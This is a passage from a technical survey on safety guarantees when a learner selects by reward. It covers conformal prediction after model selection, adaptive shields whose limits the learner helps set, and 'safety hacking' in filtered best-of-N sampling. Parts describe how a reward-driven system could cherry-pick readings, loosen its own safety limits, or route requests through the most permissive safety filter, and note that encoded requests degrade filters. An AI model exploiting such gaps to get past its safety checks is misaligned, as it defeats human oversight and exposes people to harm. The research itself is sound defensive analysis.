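$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{n}\Big)(1-\alpha)-\frac{\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2K)}+\tfrac13}{\sqrt n}$$

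For a 90% target, 500 calibration cases and 400 predictors, this guarantees coverage of at least 80.5%. Choosing separately for each input guarantees $1-K\alpha$, which at the same target falls to zero with ten predictors.

Calibration gives every predictor nearly the same miss rate, so choosing one in advance can exploit hardly any difference in their gaps. A predictor may still look narrow by luck, because the calibration cases happened to suit it and made its cut-off too low. This effect shrinks as $n$ grows and increases only with the square root of $\ln K$, as in the general selection formula. More recordings do not help a robot that chooses afresh for each pedestrian, because it exploits differences between inputs, not errors in the cut-offs. The next section describes adaptive controllers whose guarantee requires that choices not be based on observed values.

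The luck can still matter when data are scarce. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2026) simulated regression problems with 300 input variables, where each model used a random tenth of them. In one setting, with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, uncorrected selection covered 88.3% when choosing between two models and 81.5% when choosing among 1,600. With 200 models, coverage rose from 80.0% at 50 calibration cases to 87.9% at 600. When Yang and Kuchibhotla's method chose among 1,200 candidates, coverage stayed close to 90% on six real datasets and fell to 85% at worst on synthetic data.

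Their remedy is to split the data into three parts, using one to train the predictors, a second to pick the one with the smallest sets, and a third to recalculate that predictor's cut-off. The usual proof applies because the third part played no role in the choice. The drawback is that each step has fewer cases to work with. On average, the uncorrected intervals were 10% narrower than the intervals from this method on the real datasets and 25% narrower on the synthetic data.

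Liang and colleagues avoid the extra split by building the selection into the calibration. Ordinary selection breaks exchangeability because the calibration cases influence which model is chosen, but the new case's answer does not. Their method, ModSel-CP, tries every possible answer for the new case. For each one, it adds the new case with that answer to the calibration data, picks the model with the narrowest intervals on the enlarged data, and keeps the answer if its error is within that model's cut-off. When the trial answer is the true one, all $n+1$ cases affect the selection in the same way, so the guarantee holds again. For the simplest kind of interval, the result is the chosen model's interval joined with equally wide ones around the forecasts of models that were nearly chosen.

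They tested the methods on protein-structure data with 400 models, 500 calibration cases and a 90% target.

| Method | Statistical coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Selection built into the calibration (ModSel-CP) | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Fresh data after selection | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Stricter level, calculated from the bound above | 99.2% | 19.76 |

The best single model, calibrated without any selection, produced intervals with an average width of 14.01. The uncorrected choice produced intervals 3% narrower, which means this extra narrowness came from cut-offs that were too low. ModSel-CP removed that gain, and its intervals were about 1% wider than the best model's. The bound-based correction widened the intervals far more, and with only 100 calibration cases it made them infinitely wide even when choosing between just two models.

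### Merging the sets

The company could also combine all the predictors' sets instead of choosing one. Alami, Zakharia and Ben Taieb (2026) compare several ways of doing this in *Symmetric Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Efficient Uncertainty Sets*. Keeping only the answers that all $K$ sets contain gives small sets but guarantees coverage of only $1-K\alpha$, the same as taking the smallest set. Keeping the answers that more than half of the sets contain guarantees coverage of $1-2\alpha$, regardless of how the predictors' misses depend on each other.

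The majority rule also works for rule sets. Suppose ten rule sets each miss 1% of harmful actions, and an action goes ahead only if more than half of them allow it. On average, 0.1 sets miss a harmful action, so five or more sets miss the same action at most 2% of the time. The earlier compromise, which required two approvals, let through far less than 2% of harmful actions when misses were independent, but it can let through up to 5% when misses come in pairs.

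Alami and colleagues get the full $1-\alpha$ by combining the predictors' scores before calibration. They divide each predictor's scores by their average to put them all on the same scale, add up the scores for each case, and calibrate the total as if it came from a single predictor. Adding is the default, but the guarantee holds for any formula that treats the predictors alike. A variant of the method uses the data to pick a formula that gives smaller sets while keeping the full $1-\alpha$.

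### When conditions change

The guarantees above, except the one for an online version of stable selection, assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If roadworks send schoolchildren down a street where the company recorded only commuters, the 1.2-metre cut-off will have been calculated without any data on schoolchildren. Dividing $\alpha$ by ten makes the sets wider, but nobody can say whether they are wide enough, and new recordings of commuters do not help. The predictors may also stop having equal miss rates. Even choosing a predictor in advance by average width could then favor one whose sets have become too small. Liang and colleagues leave open whether their method can be adapted to data that are not exchangeable.

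Hegazy and colleagues have a partial answer for predictors that learn the true position after each forecast and keep adjusting their sets. These predictors can hold the long-run miss rate at $\alpha$ no matter how the data change. Stable selection among them keeps the long-run miss rate at or below $\alpha e^{\eta}+\tau$.

They tested this on electricity-pricing data, using ten forecasters that switched models every 50 steps, and compared it with an earlier method that weighted forecasters only by the past sizes of their sets. With a target miss rate of 10%, both methods missed between 9% and 10% of the time, but the average interval was 0.32 wide with stable selection and 0.69 with the earlier method. On a synthetic series the widths were almost equal, at 4.23 and 4.40. Looking at the current sets before choosing can therefore make intervals much narrower, even after allowing for what the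 guarantee requires. But a long-run average allows misses to cluster, and the robot's could all come in the first weeks after the roadworks begin.

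## Controllers that set their own safety limits

Some controllers run under a single safety limit that loosens as they learn about their surroundings. In one design with a full proof, the learner helps determine how far the limit loosens, and a looser limit usually brings it more reward. The proof still holds because the design restricts the information available to the learner when it helps set the limit.

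### A shield for a train

A *shield* is a program that checks every action a learner proposes before the machine carries it out. It allows an action only if a proof, based on equations of the machine's motion, shows that the machine can still continue safely afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes a fallback action covered by the same proof. The shield works even if the learner is untrained or badly trained, because the proof holds for any sequence of actions the shield allows.

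Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that has to stop before a certain point on the track. If the train is moving at $v$ metres per second and its brakes slow it by $b$ metres per second every second, it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. Once per control cycle, the learner chooses between accelerating and braking. The shield lets it accelerate only if

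$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} \le e$$

Here $x$ is the train's position, $T$ is the length of a cycle, $A$ is the acceleration and $e$ is the point the train must not pass. The left-hand side is the place where the train would come to rest if it accelerated for one full cycle and then braked. The shield always allows braking, which is the fallback. So a train that can stop in time at the start of a cycle can still stop in time at the end, whatever the learner does, and it never passes $e$.

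Nobody knows $b$ exactly, because a downhill slope works against the brakes. In one case study, the brakes slow the train by 4 m/s² on the level, and the slope can reduce that by up to 3 m/s². Without further information, the shield has to use the worst case, $b$ = 1 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 450 metres at 30 m/s. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 1 m/s², then $b$ is at least 3 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 150 metres, so the train can stay at full speed for another 300 metres.

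This extra permissiveness is harmless if the measurements are right. But if the slope really takes away 2, the train needs 225 metres to stop and runs 75 metres past the point.

### Spending a budget of failure probability

The train measures the slope's pull as it goes, with some random error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shield can combine several readings into an upper limit on the pull at the train's current position:

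$$\sum_i w_i\big(\omega_i + k|x-x_i|\big) + z_\varepsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the reading taken at position $x_i$, and $k$ is the most the pull can change per metre of track. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The last term is a safety margin, with $z_\varepsilon$ chosen so that the upper limit is too low with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Putting all the weight on the nearest reading makes the first term small, while spreading the weight evenly makes the margin small. With $\sigma = 0.3$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the margin is 1.43 m/s² for a single reading and 0.29 m/s² for 25 equally weighted ones.

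An engineer sets a total budget of failure probability, for example $10^{-6}$. Each new upper limit uses up its $\varepsilon$ from this budget. If too little remains, the shield skips the update and keeps its current limits. The learner decides when to ask for an update, how to weight the readings and how much of the budget to use. Feng and colleagues call the part of the learner that makes these decisions the *inference policy*. It can learn from reward, just as the part that drives the train does.

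Splitting a total error probability of $10^{-6}$ evenly over a hundred updates gives each one $10^{-8}$, which makes each margin only 18% wider than a single update at $10^{-6}$ would need. The shield can then use the tightest upper limit it has, because the total already accounts for each limit's chance of being wrong. The same reasoning applies to making every prediction set stricter before choosing the smallest.

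### What the learner may not know

Suppose ten readings from the same spot each give an upper limit that is wrong 1% of the time. A learner with access to the readings would pick the lowest limit, since that allows the most speed. The chance of an error would then be 9.6% if the errors are independent and could reach 10% if they are not, as with the ten rule sets that each missed 1% of harmful actions. The shield would count only 1% against the budget.

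Averaging the ten readings with equal weights, fixed beforehand, gives an upper limit that really is wrong only 1% of the time. This limit is also slightly tighter, lying on average 0.74 standard deviations above the true value, compared with 0.79 for the lowest of the ten individual limits. In this example, then, a learner does not need to pick the most favorable reading to get a limit that tight.

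The first prohibition is therefore against letting the learner's choice depend on the measured values. The choice may depend on which readings exist and where the train took them. The software enforces this by filling in the values only after the learner has specified the readings, the weights and the share of the budget. Feng and colleagues compare the forbidden behavior to *p-hacking*, in which a researcher analyzes data in many ways and reports the analysis that gave the desired result.

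The second prohibition is against reusing a reading in a later control cycle. Once the shield has updated its limit, the learner can see the new limit, and the train's next position may depend on it. Both reveal something about the readings. If the limit loosened a great deal, the learner could infer that those readings were low and request them again, which would be an indirect form of cherry-picking. The software therefore marks each reading as used at the end of the cycle, though several calculations within one cycle may share it.

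With both prohibitions in place, the theorem guarantees that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the budget, however the learner allocates it. This guarantee assumes that the equations describe the real machine, including the steepest possible slope, that the measurement errors follow the stated distribution, and that the machine starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

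### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the design in four simulations:

- A freight train goes back and forth over the same hill.
- A train faces a new track in every episode. One version has an accurate sensor and a quickly changing slope, and the other has a noisy sensor and a slowly changing slope.
- A robot with a lamp has to find a bridge and cross a river at night.
- An aircraft has to avoid another one that may or may not cooperate.

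The freight train had a budget of $10^{-3}$ for all of training, while the others had $10^{-7}$ per episode. The table gives the reward after training and the number of crashes during training, both averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
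| New tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| New tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes, in training or afterwards. The unshielded aircraft still crashed 25 times in 10,000 steps of testing. The robot with the fixed shield never crossed the river, because a shield that cannot learn the bridge's location never lets the robot onto it. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk up to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

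The learned inference policies made sensible choices. With the noisy sensor, a fixed scheme that used the readings at every step earned 6.4, one that saved them up for 20 steps earned 8.7, and the learned policy earned 9.1. With the accurate sensor, using the readings at every step earned the most, 9.6, and the learned policy again earned 9.1.

In the aircraft task, the reward directly favored a looser limit. The shield allows gentler maneuvers if it can infer that the other aircraft is cooperating, and the learner received a bonus of 0.2 for every step after it had drawn that inference. It could draw on two independent reports, each of which wrongly clears an uncooperative aircraft once in 10,000 cases. Relying on one report would have carried a risk of $10^{-4}$, a thousand times the risk budget, while relying on both carried a risk of $10^{-8}$, which was within it. The learner could therefore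 collect the bonus only when both reports indicated cooperation, however much it stood to gain from acting on one.

Safety then depends on who sets the budget. Feng and colleagues also trained the controller for the train with the noisy sensor under five per-episode budgets. Average reward was 8.6 with a budget of $10^{-9}$ and 10.2 with a budget of $10^{-1}$. The average number of crashes during training was zero for the three smallest budgets, 0.3 for $10^{-3}$ and 124 for $10^{-1}$. A company that chose among the five budgets by reward would pick $10^{-1}$, which accounted for nearly all the crashes.

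That matches the strong form of the question, but the five shields' certificates were not equally strict. The loosest guaranteed only that at most 10% of episodes would fail, and the crash rate stayed within that limit, at about 3% or less (124 crashes in at least 4,000 episodes). In the other tasks, looser budgets led to almost no crashes. The aircraft's reward rose from 6.0 to 10.1 across the same range of budgets with no crashes, although the bonus for inferring cooperation probably accounts for part of the rise.

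Engineers can also use the reward to discourage using the budget. At each step before the end of the episode, the trains on new tracks received an extra 0.1 if some of the budget remained.

### Errors that repeat

The two prohibitions stop the learner from exploiting random errors, but they don't protect against an error that recurs in the same kind of place. Suppose the sensor understates the downhill pull on bridges. The learner sets the weights before it sees the readings, but over thousands of training episodes it can learn that readings taken on bridges tend to be followed by a looser limit and an earlier arrival. It may then give those readings more weight, because the rules let it set weights by position.

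This preference is harmless if the stated error distribution is correct, because no place then has systematically lower errors than another. If the distribution is wrong in some places, training for reward steers the budget toward them. The size of this effect is unknown because the simulated trains and sensors matched the shield's assumptions.

A change in the machine can also leave the shield with an outdated limit. The shield keeps the tightest estimate it has made of each quantity that the model treats as constant, such as how strongly the brakes respond to a command. If the brakes wear out later, the limit does not become stricter again.

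### Tuning a barrier for reward

Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, give the learner more direct control of the limit. A *control barrier function* $h$ assigns every state a safety margin, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For a round obstacle, they use the squared distance from its center minus its squared radius. The controller has to choose actions that satisfy

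$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

The decay rate $\gamma$ is the largest share of the margin that the machine may use in one step. Starting from a margin of 10, a machine with $\gamma = 0.1$ must keep at least 9 after one step and 8.1 after two, while a machine with $\gamma = 1$ may drop to zero in one step. The learner chooses the decay rate, and if the equations of motion are correct, the margin never becomes negative under any of these rates.

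The limits are no longer equally safe if the equations are wrong. Suppose wheel slip reduces the margin by 0.5 more than the equations predict. With $\gamma = 1$, the machine can hit the obstacle on the first step. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the margin after that step is at least 8.5, and the machine cannot hit the obstacle before the eleventh step even if the slip recurs on every step. A simulator without wheel slip gives the learner no reason to prefer the lower rate.

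The controller uses *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action, adjusts both the planning weights and the safety limit. In the first version, the controller chooses a decay rate at every step and is penalized for departing from a reference rate, while Q-learning tunes the reference rate and the penalty. In the other two versions, a neural network sets the decay rate from the current state, and one of these networks also has a memory of earlier steps.

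The guarantee is weaker than the inequality suggests. A machine with limited acceleration may reach a state where no action satisfies the condition, so the controller is allowed to violate it for a large penalty. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues do not guarantee that a plan satisfying the condition will always exist. They also assume that the equations of motion are known. The simulated vehicle, a point moving in a plane, followed exactly the equations the controller used for planning.

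In the first version, with one stationary obstacle, training cut the total cost from 21,712 to 7,156. The vehicle drove faster, and the controller's chosen decay rate spiked near the obstacle, so the limit was loosest where an error in the equations would do the most damage. Training hardly changed the learned reference rate. It mostly adjusted the planning weights to favor speed, and at higher speed the controller needed a looser limit to get past the obstacle.

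The network without memory did the opposite, lowering the decay rate near the obstacle and raising it again afterwards. It also cut the cost further, from 21,892 to 6,627. Training for reward can therefore tighten a limit close to a hazard if slowing down there improves the route.

The network also tightened the limit in a harder test with two moving obstacles and a stationary one. Before training, the vehicle hit one of the moving obstacles. After training, it avoided all three in the run that the paper illustrates, and the network had lowered the decay rate for the obstacle that the vehicle had hit before. Breaking the barrier condition added to the training cost, so $\lambda$ was negative within the simulation, but wheel slip on a real floor would not have added to that cost.

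The network with memory achieved a lower total cost than the one without, 14,026 against 15,194, and passed closer to the obstacle. The closer pass is harmless permissiveness in a simulation with perfect equations, but on a real vehicle it could also be a coverage gap, and the reward would be the same in either case. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work and report example routes rather than counts of violations.

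### Trying out a choice with a safe policy in reserve

The learner in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* chooses a policy, which involves a guess about the task it faces. The limit on cost stays fixed. Reward guides the choice of policy, but the algorithm tests each choice on the real task.

Training takes place in simulation, where violations hurt nobody. The learner samples many tasks and, for each task in a representative set, finds a near-best policy and its expected reward and cost. It also finds one cautious policy that satisfies the limit in every task by a margin.

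In the real world, the learner does not know which task it has been given. It proceeds as follows:

1. Select the policy with the highest predicted reward.
2. At the start of each run, draw at random between this policy and the cautious one. The selected policy's probability is zero at first.
3. Compare the measured rewards and costs with the predictions for this mixture.
4. If they differ by more than chance and the known training error can explain, discard the selected policy and return to step 1.
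5. If they still agree after enough runs, raise the selected policy's probability and continue.

With high probability, every mixture of policies the learner uses satisfies the limit. But the limit applies only to average cost, so a permitted mixture can include runs of a policy that would break the limit on its own.

The proof assumes that the real task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that a single policy can satisfy the limit in all of them with some margin. Halving this margin at least quadruples the number of trial runs in the guarantee, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

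The experiment used a seven-by-seven grid in which a robot sometimes moves in a random direction and has to limit its time in unsafe cells. The best route is a shortcut between the unsafe cells when random moves are rare, but follows the edge of the grid when they are more common. Over ten test tasks, the new algorithm and three existing ones all stayed within the limit. The new algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best existing one.

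In this grid, less slipping should mean a higher predicted reward, so a learner that chooses policies by predicted reward starts with the most optimistic model of the floor. The trial runs make this tolerable because, if the floor is more slippery than the selected policy was designed for, the measured costs and rewards differ from the predictions and the learner drops the policy, usually before using it much.

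This protection covers only harm that the learner can measure. A collision that the robot's sensors don't register cannot count against a policy. The protection also depends on the cautious policy, which the experimenters computed for the most slippery floor in the training range. On a more slippery floor, even the first runs could exceed the limit. The paper leaves such shifts between training and use to future work.

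### Limits that follow the traffic

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) deals with changing conditions. Its system, LILAC+, controls a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway. The system tracks how dense the traffic is, how aggressively others drive and how noisy the sensors are. It forecasts how these conditions will change and adjusts three limits.

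The first limit sets minimum gaps and times to collision to suit the forecast. The second tightens these when conditions seem likely to change faster than the car can adapt. The third caps the safety cost of each step to keep the total within a budget. This budget is for accumulated safety cost, not probability of failure as in the train example. With 10 units left and 100 steps to go, the basic cap is 0.1 per step, and a forecast of dense, aggressive traffic might halve it. An action must satisfy all three limits, which is the strict way to combine rule sets.

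The car learns to drive from reward, but fixed formulas set its safety limits, so the learner has less influence over them than in the other designs. However, one of the formulas selects for luck, because LILAC+ estimates how fast the car can adapt from the largest recent change in conditions that it handled without an emergency fallback. A single lucky recovery can raise this estimate and loosen the limits. The system uses a cautious default only when it has no recoveries to base the estimate on.

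The system guarantees that every action satisfies the limits, provided it can find such an action. The limits are appropriate if the detected and forecast conditions are accurate enough and the formulas are right. The experiments did not test the detection of conditions, because LILAC+ read them directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, and mistaking dense traffic for light traffic would loosen all three limits.

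Under the strongest changes in conditions, Tomashevskiy reports the following averages over 30 runs.

| Limits | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Compared with fixed limits, the adaptive ones reduced violations by two thirds and reward by 8%. A learner that chose between the two based on reward would pick the fixed limits and commit three times as many violations. Two options are too few to establish a tendency, but the weak form predicts this order. The adaptive limits also left about 5% less clearance around the car, so they improved safety by keeping distance at the right moments, which did not increase the car's reward.

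## Safety filters followed by reward ranking

Developers of language models sometimes fix a safety limit and select for reward within it. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a safety filter discards some of them, and the system returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. Unlike the controllers in the last section, this system cannot influence its limit. The filter can still provide much less protection if the harmful answers that get past it tend to have the highest rewards.

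### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N sampling* is the same procedure without the filter. A language model independently writes $N$ answers to one prompt, a reward model scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call it one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it.

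A larger $N$ makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad one whose score is far too high. On school maths problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the scores kept rising. Average scores can hide this problem. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports that the number of unacceptable answers grew with $N$ even as the average reward improved.

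Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes filtering followed by ranking on a software repair benchmark, although the filter checked whether the code still worked rather than whether it was safe. The system made several attempts at each repair, discarded those that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to pick among the rest. Claude Opus 4 scored 79.4% with this method and 72.5% without it.

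### Filter errors and their amplification

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes the case where the filter checks safety. It defines *safety hacking* as returning an unsafe answer that passes the filter. The term does not imply that any component is trying to fool the filter.

The failure has two stages. First, the filter passes some unsafe answers. Then the system ranks the answers that passed by reward and returns the top one. If the unsafe answers tend to have the highest scores, ranking returns an unsafe answer more often than choosing at random from the same set would.

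For any score $t$, let $a$ be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $u$ be the probability that it is unsafe, passes and scores above $t$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe answer returned}) \ge (1-a)^N-(1-a-u)^N$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the $N$ samples include at least one unsafe survivor above $t$ and no safe survivor above $t$, in which case the system must return an unsafe answer. The bound holds for every $t$, so we can choose the $t$ that makes it highest.

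Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. With $t$ set at the highest safe score, $a$ is 0 and $u$ is 0.01, so the bound is $1-0.99^N$. That is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. If another 0.1% of samples are safe answers that score above $t$, the bound for 100 samples is still 57%.

### Why an accurate filter is not enough

The filter in this example could be right about 99% of samples, averaged over everything the model writes. But the system returns only the top-scoring answer, so its safety depends on how often the filter is wrong about the highest-scoring answers.

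Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has only two possible answers. The model gives the unsafe one with probability $\varepsilon$, the filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the average errors of the filter and the reward model both shrink to zero, but about $3/\varepsilon$ samples are always enough to make an unsafe answer 95% likely. A better filter helps if the number of samples stays the same. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 0.01% reduces the risk with 100 samples from 63% to 1%, and it then takes a hundred times as many samples to bring the risk back to 63%.

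Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how reliable a filter is on difficult prompts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the share of wrong answers among those that pass an imperfect math checker. Suppose the checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the passing answers are wrong if the model solves the problem half the time, but about half are wrong if it solves the problem one time in a hundred. Similarly, when a model rarely answers a prompt safely, a larger share of the answers that pass a safety filter will be unsafe.

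Safety hacking becomes certain as $N$ grows only if there is a threshold, which can rise with $N$, such that the expected number of safe survivors scoring above it falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe survivors above it grows without limit. The unsafe survivors' scores therefore need the heavier upper tail. Normally distributed errors meet this condition if true rewards are bounded and the reward model's errors vary more on unsafe survivors than on safe ones, whereas Kwa and colleagues needed much heavier tails for their result. Unsafe survivors can be arbitrarily rare, but the rarer they are, the more samples safety hacking takes.

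The condition can hold for only some prompts. If it holds for a tenth of all prompts, the overall rate of unsafe answers eventually reaches at least about 10%.

### Experiments

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a toy problem. Each sample had a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Among samples that passed, safe ones had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe samples that passed and 1.0 on the unsafe ones.

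The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the errors on unsafe answers that passed the filter also had a standard deviation of 0.2, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples, because those answers' lower true reward then kept them from ranking first.

The second experiment used real models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, generated 256 answers to each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. The main filter was Meta's Llama Guard 3, and the main reward model was Beaver. The researchers used a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections, to determine which answers were unsafe. They then swapped in another reward model, Skywork, and another filter, Google's ShieldGemma. The table gives unsafe answers as a percentage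 of the answers returned.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, $N=1$ | Unsafe, $N=256$ | No safe answer passed, $N=256$ | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones, $N=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

The last two columns divide the failures at 256 samples by cause. Most of these failures happened even though a safe answer had also passed the filter. GPT-5 mini graded the final answers selected with Beaver for being both safe and helpful, and its grades fell as $N$ grew while Beaver's scores rose.

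Replacing Beaver with Skywork reversed the trend, even though the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety labels stayed the same. Beaver's training may explain part of this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) notes that the method behind Beaver trains one model for reward and a separate one for harm, so the reward model is less likely to mark down a harmful answer that is also useful.

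These increases fall far short of the near-certainty in the toy problem. The rise with ShieldGemma is weaker evidence than the rise with Llama Guard, since the two ShieldGemma rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and it may be less reliable on the unusual answers that a search for high scores can turn up. The Skywork comparison is stronger evidence, because changing only the ranking halved the number of failures at 256 samples.

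More sampling also makes the system answer more often. ShieldGemma rejected every sample 14% of the time when the system drew one sample, but only 1% of the time when it drew 256. As a result, harmful requests that would have gone unanswered received an answer, whether safe or unsafe.

### Limiting concentration

Wachi and colleagues' remedy limits how far the final choice may depart from a random draw among the survivors. I.e., it restricts how much probability the ranking can concentrate on a few answers. Let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe answers among the survivors, and let $C$ be the average factor by which ranking has raised the probability of the answers that the system returns. Then

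$$\Pr(\text{unsafe answer returned}) \le \kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

A random draw has $C=1$ and returns unsafe answers at the rate $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1% and $C$ is 2, the rate is at most 11%, however many answers the model writes. For best-of-N, $C$ is about half the number of answers that pass the filter, so the bound is vacuous when a few hundred pass.

To keep $C$ low, the researchers adapted a method from Huang and colleagues. The system clips all scores to a fixed range, subtracts a cut-off determined by a parameter $\beta$, drops the answers that fall below zero, and picks at random among the rest in proportion to their remaining scores. If four surviving answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=10$, they are 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%, which is close to an equal chance for each.

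No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1+R/\beta$, where $R$ is the width of the clipped range. This is the same kind of cap that stable selection places on the choice of a prediction set. In the toy problem, $R$ was 4 and $\beta$ was 1, so the 2.5% of survivors that were unsafe could make up at most 12.5% of returned answers. The measured share of unsafe answers stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With $\beta=0.02$, the cap is far looser, and the share reached 15% at 8,192 samples.

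Limiting concentration cannot remove errors that the filter has already made. The method does not identify which of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, and even a system that ignores reward returns unsafe answers at the rate $\kappa$, which was about 9% for Llama Guard. The limit can also increase the share of unsafe answers when the reward ranking favors safe ones. With Skywork and 256 samples, 8.7% of answers were unsafe under the limit, compared with 6.8% under plain best-of-N.

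Other remedies change the scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* builds a learned estimate of harm into the reward, so a borderline answer that would pass a filter loses points instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be badly wrong. Neither method helps much with a harmful answer that resembles the training examples and that the safety model rates as harmless.

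### If the system may also choose the filter

In all these experiments the system chose among answers under one filter, but the question about safety rules is about choosing among filters. The simplest case would be a choice between levels of strictness for one filter. Every answer that passes a stricter level also passes a looser one, so the loosest level always allows the highest score. A system that chose the level for reward would therefore choose the loosest, and the answer to the strong form of the question would be yes for any reward model. The amount of harm would still depend on the ranking, since a reward model like Skywork would rank many of the extra unsafe answers too low to be chosen.

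Suppose the toy problem offered two filters that make different mistakes. The better one passes all the safe answers that passed before and no unsafe ones. The worse one passes only half of those safe answers and also the unsafe 1%. With 10 samples, the better filter gives the higher average score, about 0.99 against 0.92. With 1,000 samples, the worse filter scores higher, about 1.81 against 1.39, and about 70% of the answers selected with it are unsafe.

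The order flips because losing half of several hundred safe answers hardly lowers the best score. The best of 195 scores only about 0.04 lower than the best of 390, but ten unsafe answers with widely varying scores are likely to include one that outscores every safe answer. More sampling therefore makes precision matter less and gaps matter more, which corresponds to a higher $\lambda$ in the earlier model. A system that samples heavily could choose a filter that is worse in both respects.

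If the system returns the highest-scoring answer that any filter passes, instead of using one filter chosen in advance, the filters' gaps can add up, as with rule sets, and ranking then amplifies the total. Suppose each of ten filters wrongly passes a different 0.1% of samples, all of them unsafe and scoring above every safe answer. With 100 samples, the system returns an unsafe answer 9.5% of the time if it uses one filter, and 63% of the time if it can use any of the ten.

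Real filters differ enough for this to matter. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three filters on five models' answers to harmful questions, asked with and without supporting documents. Overall, Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of the answers and ShieldGemma 16.9%. On fraud, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. On biological weapons, which had only five questions, Llama Guard flagged 4.0% and ShieldGemma 17.0%. A system that learned to send fraud questions through ShieldGemma and biological weapons questions through Llama Guard would face almost no filtering on the first topic and little on the second, and the filters' overall rates would not reveal this.

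No one seems to have measured which of these filters a reward-driven system would pick. Wachi and colleagues set ShieldGemma's threshold so that it passed about the same share of answers as Llama Guard, but they did not compare the rewards possible under each filter. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 filters and found that ShieldGemma blocked a great deal of safe material, while the larger version of Llama Guard 3 erred mostly by letting unsafe material through. Llama Guard is therefore the more permissive of the two, and a reward-driven system might easily choose it if the thresholds were not matched.

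Requiring agreement among filters corrects many of the mistakes they make separately. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of their three filters flagged it, a rule that caught 13.0% of the answers on fraud and 15.0% of those on biological weapons. Requiring agreement helps less with mistakes that filters share. Wu and colleagues tested requests disguised with a cipher or another encoding. On a scale that combines missed harm and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, the two best filters for final answers fell from 86 to 35 and from 84 to 30.

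The theorem also assumes that the model writes its answers independently and does not learn from the results. A model trained by reinforcement learning can shift toward answers that pass and score well, whether the limit is a filter or a written regulation.

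## Language models that pick the rule or reading that pays

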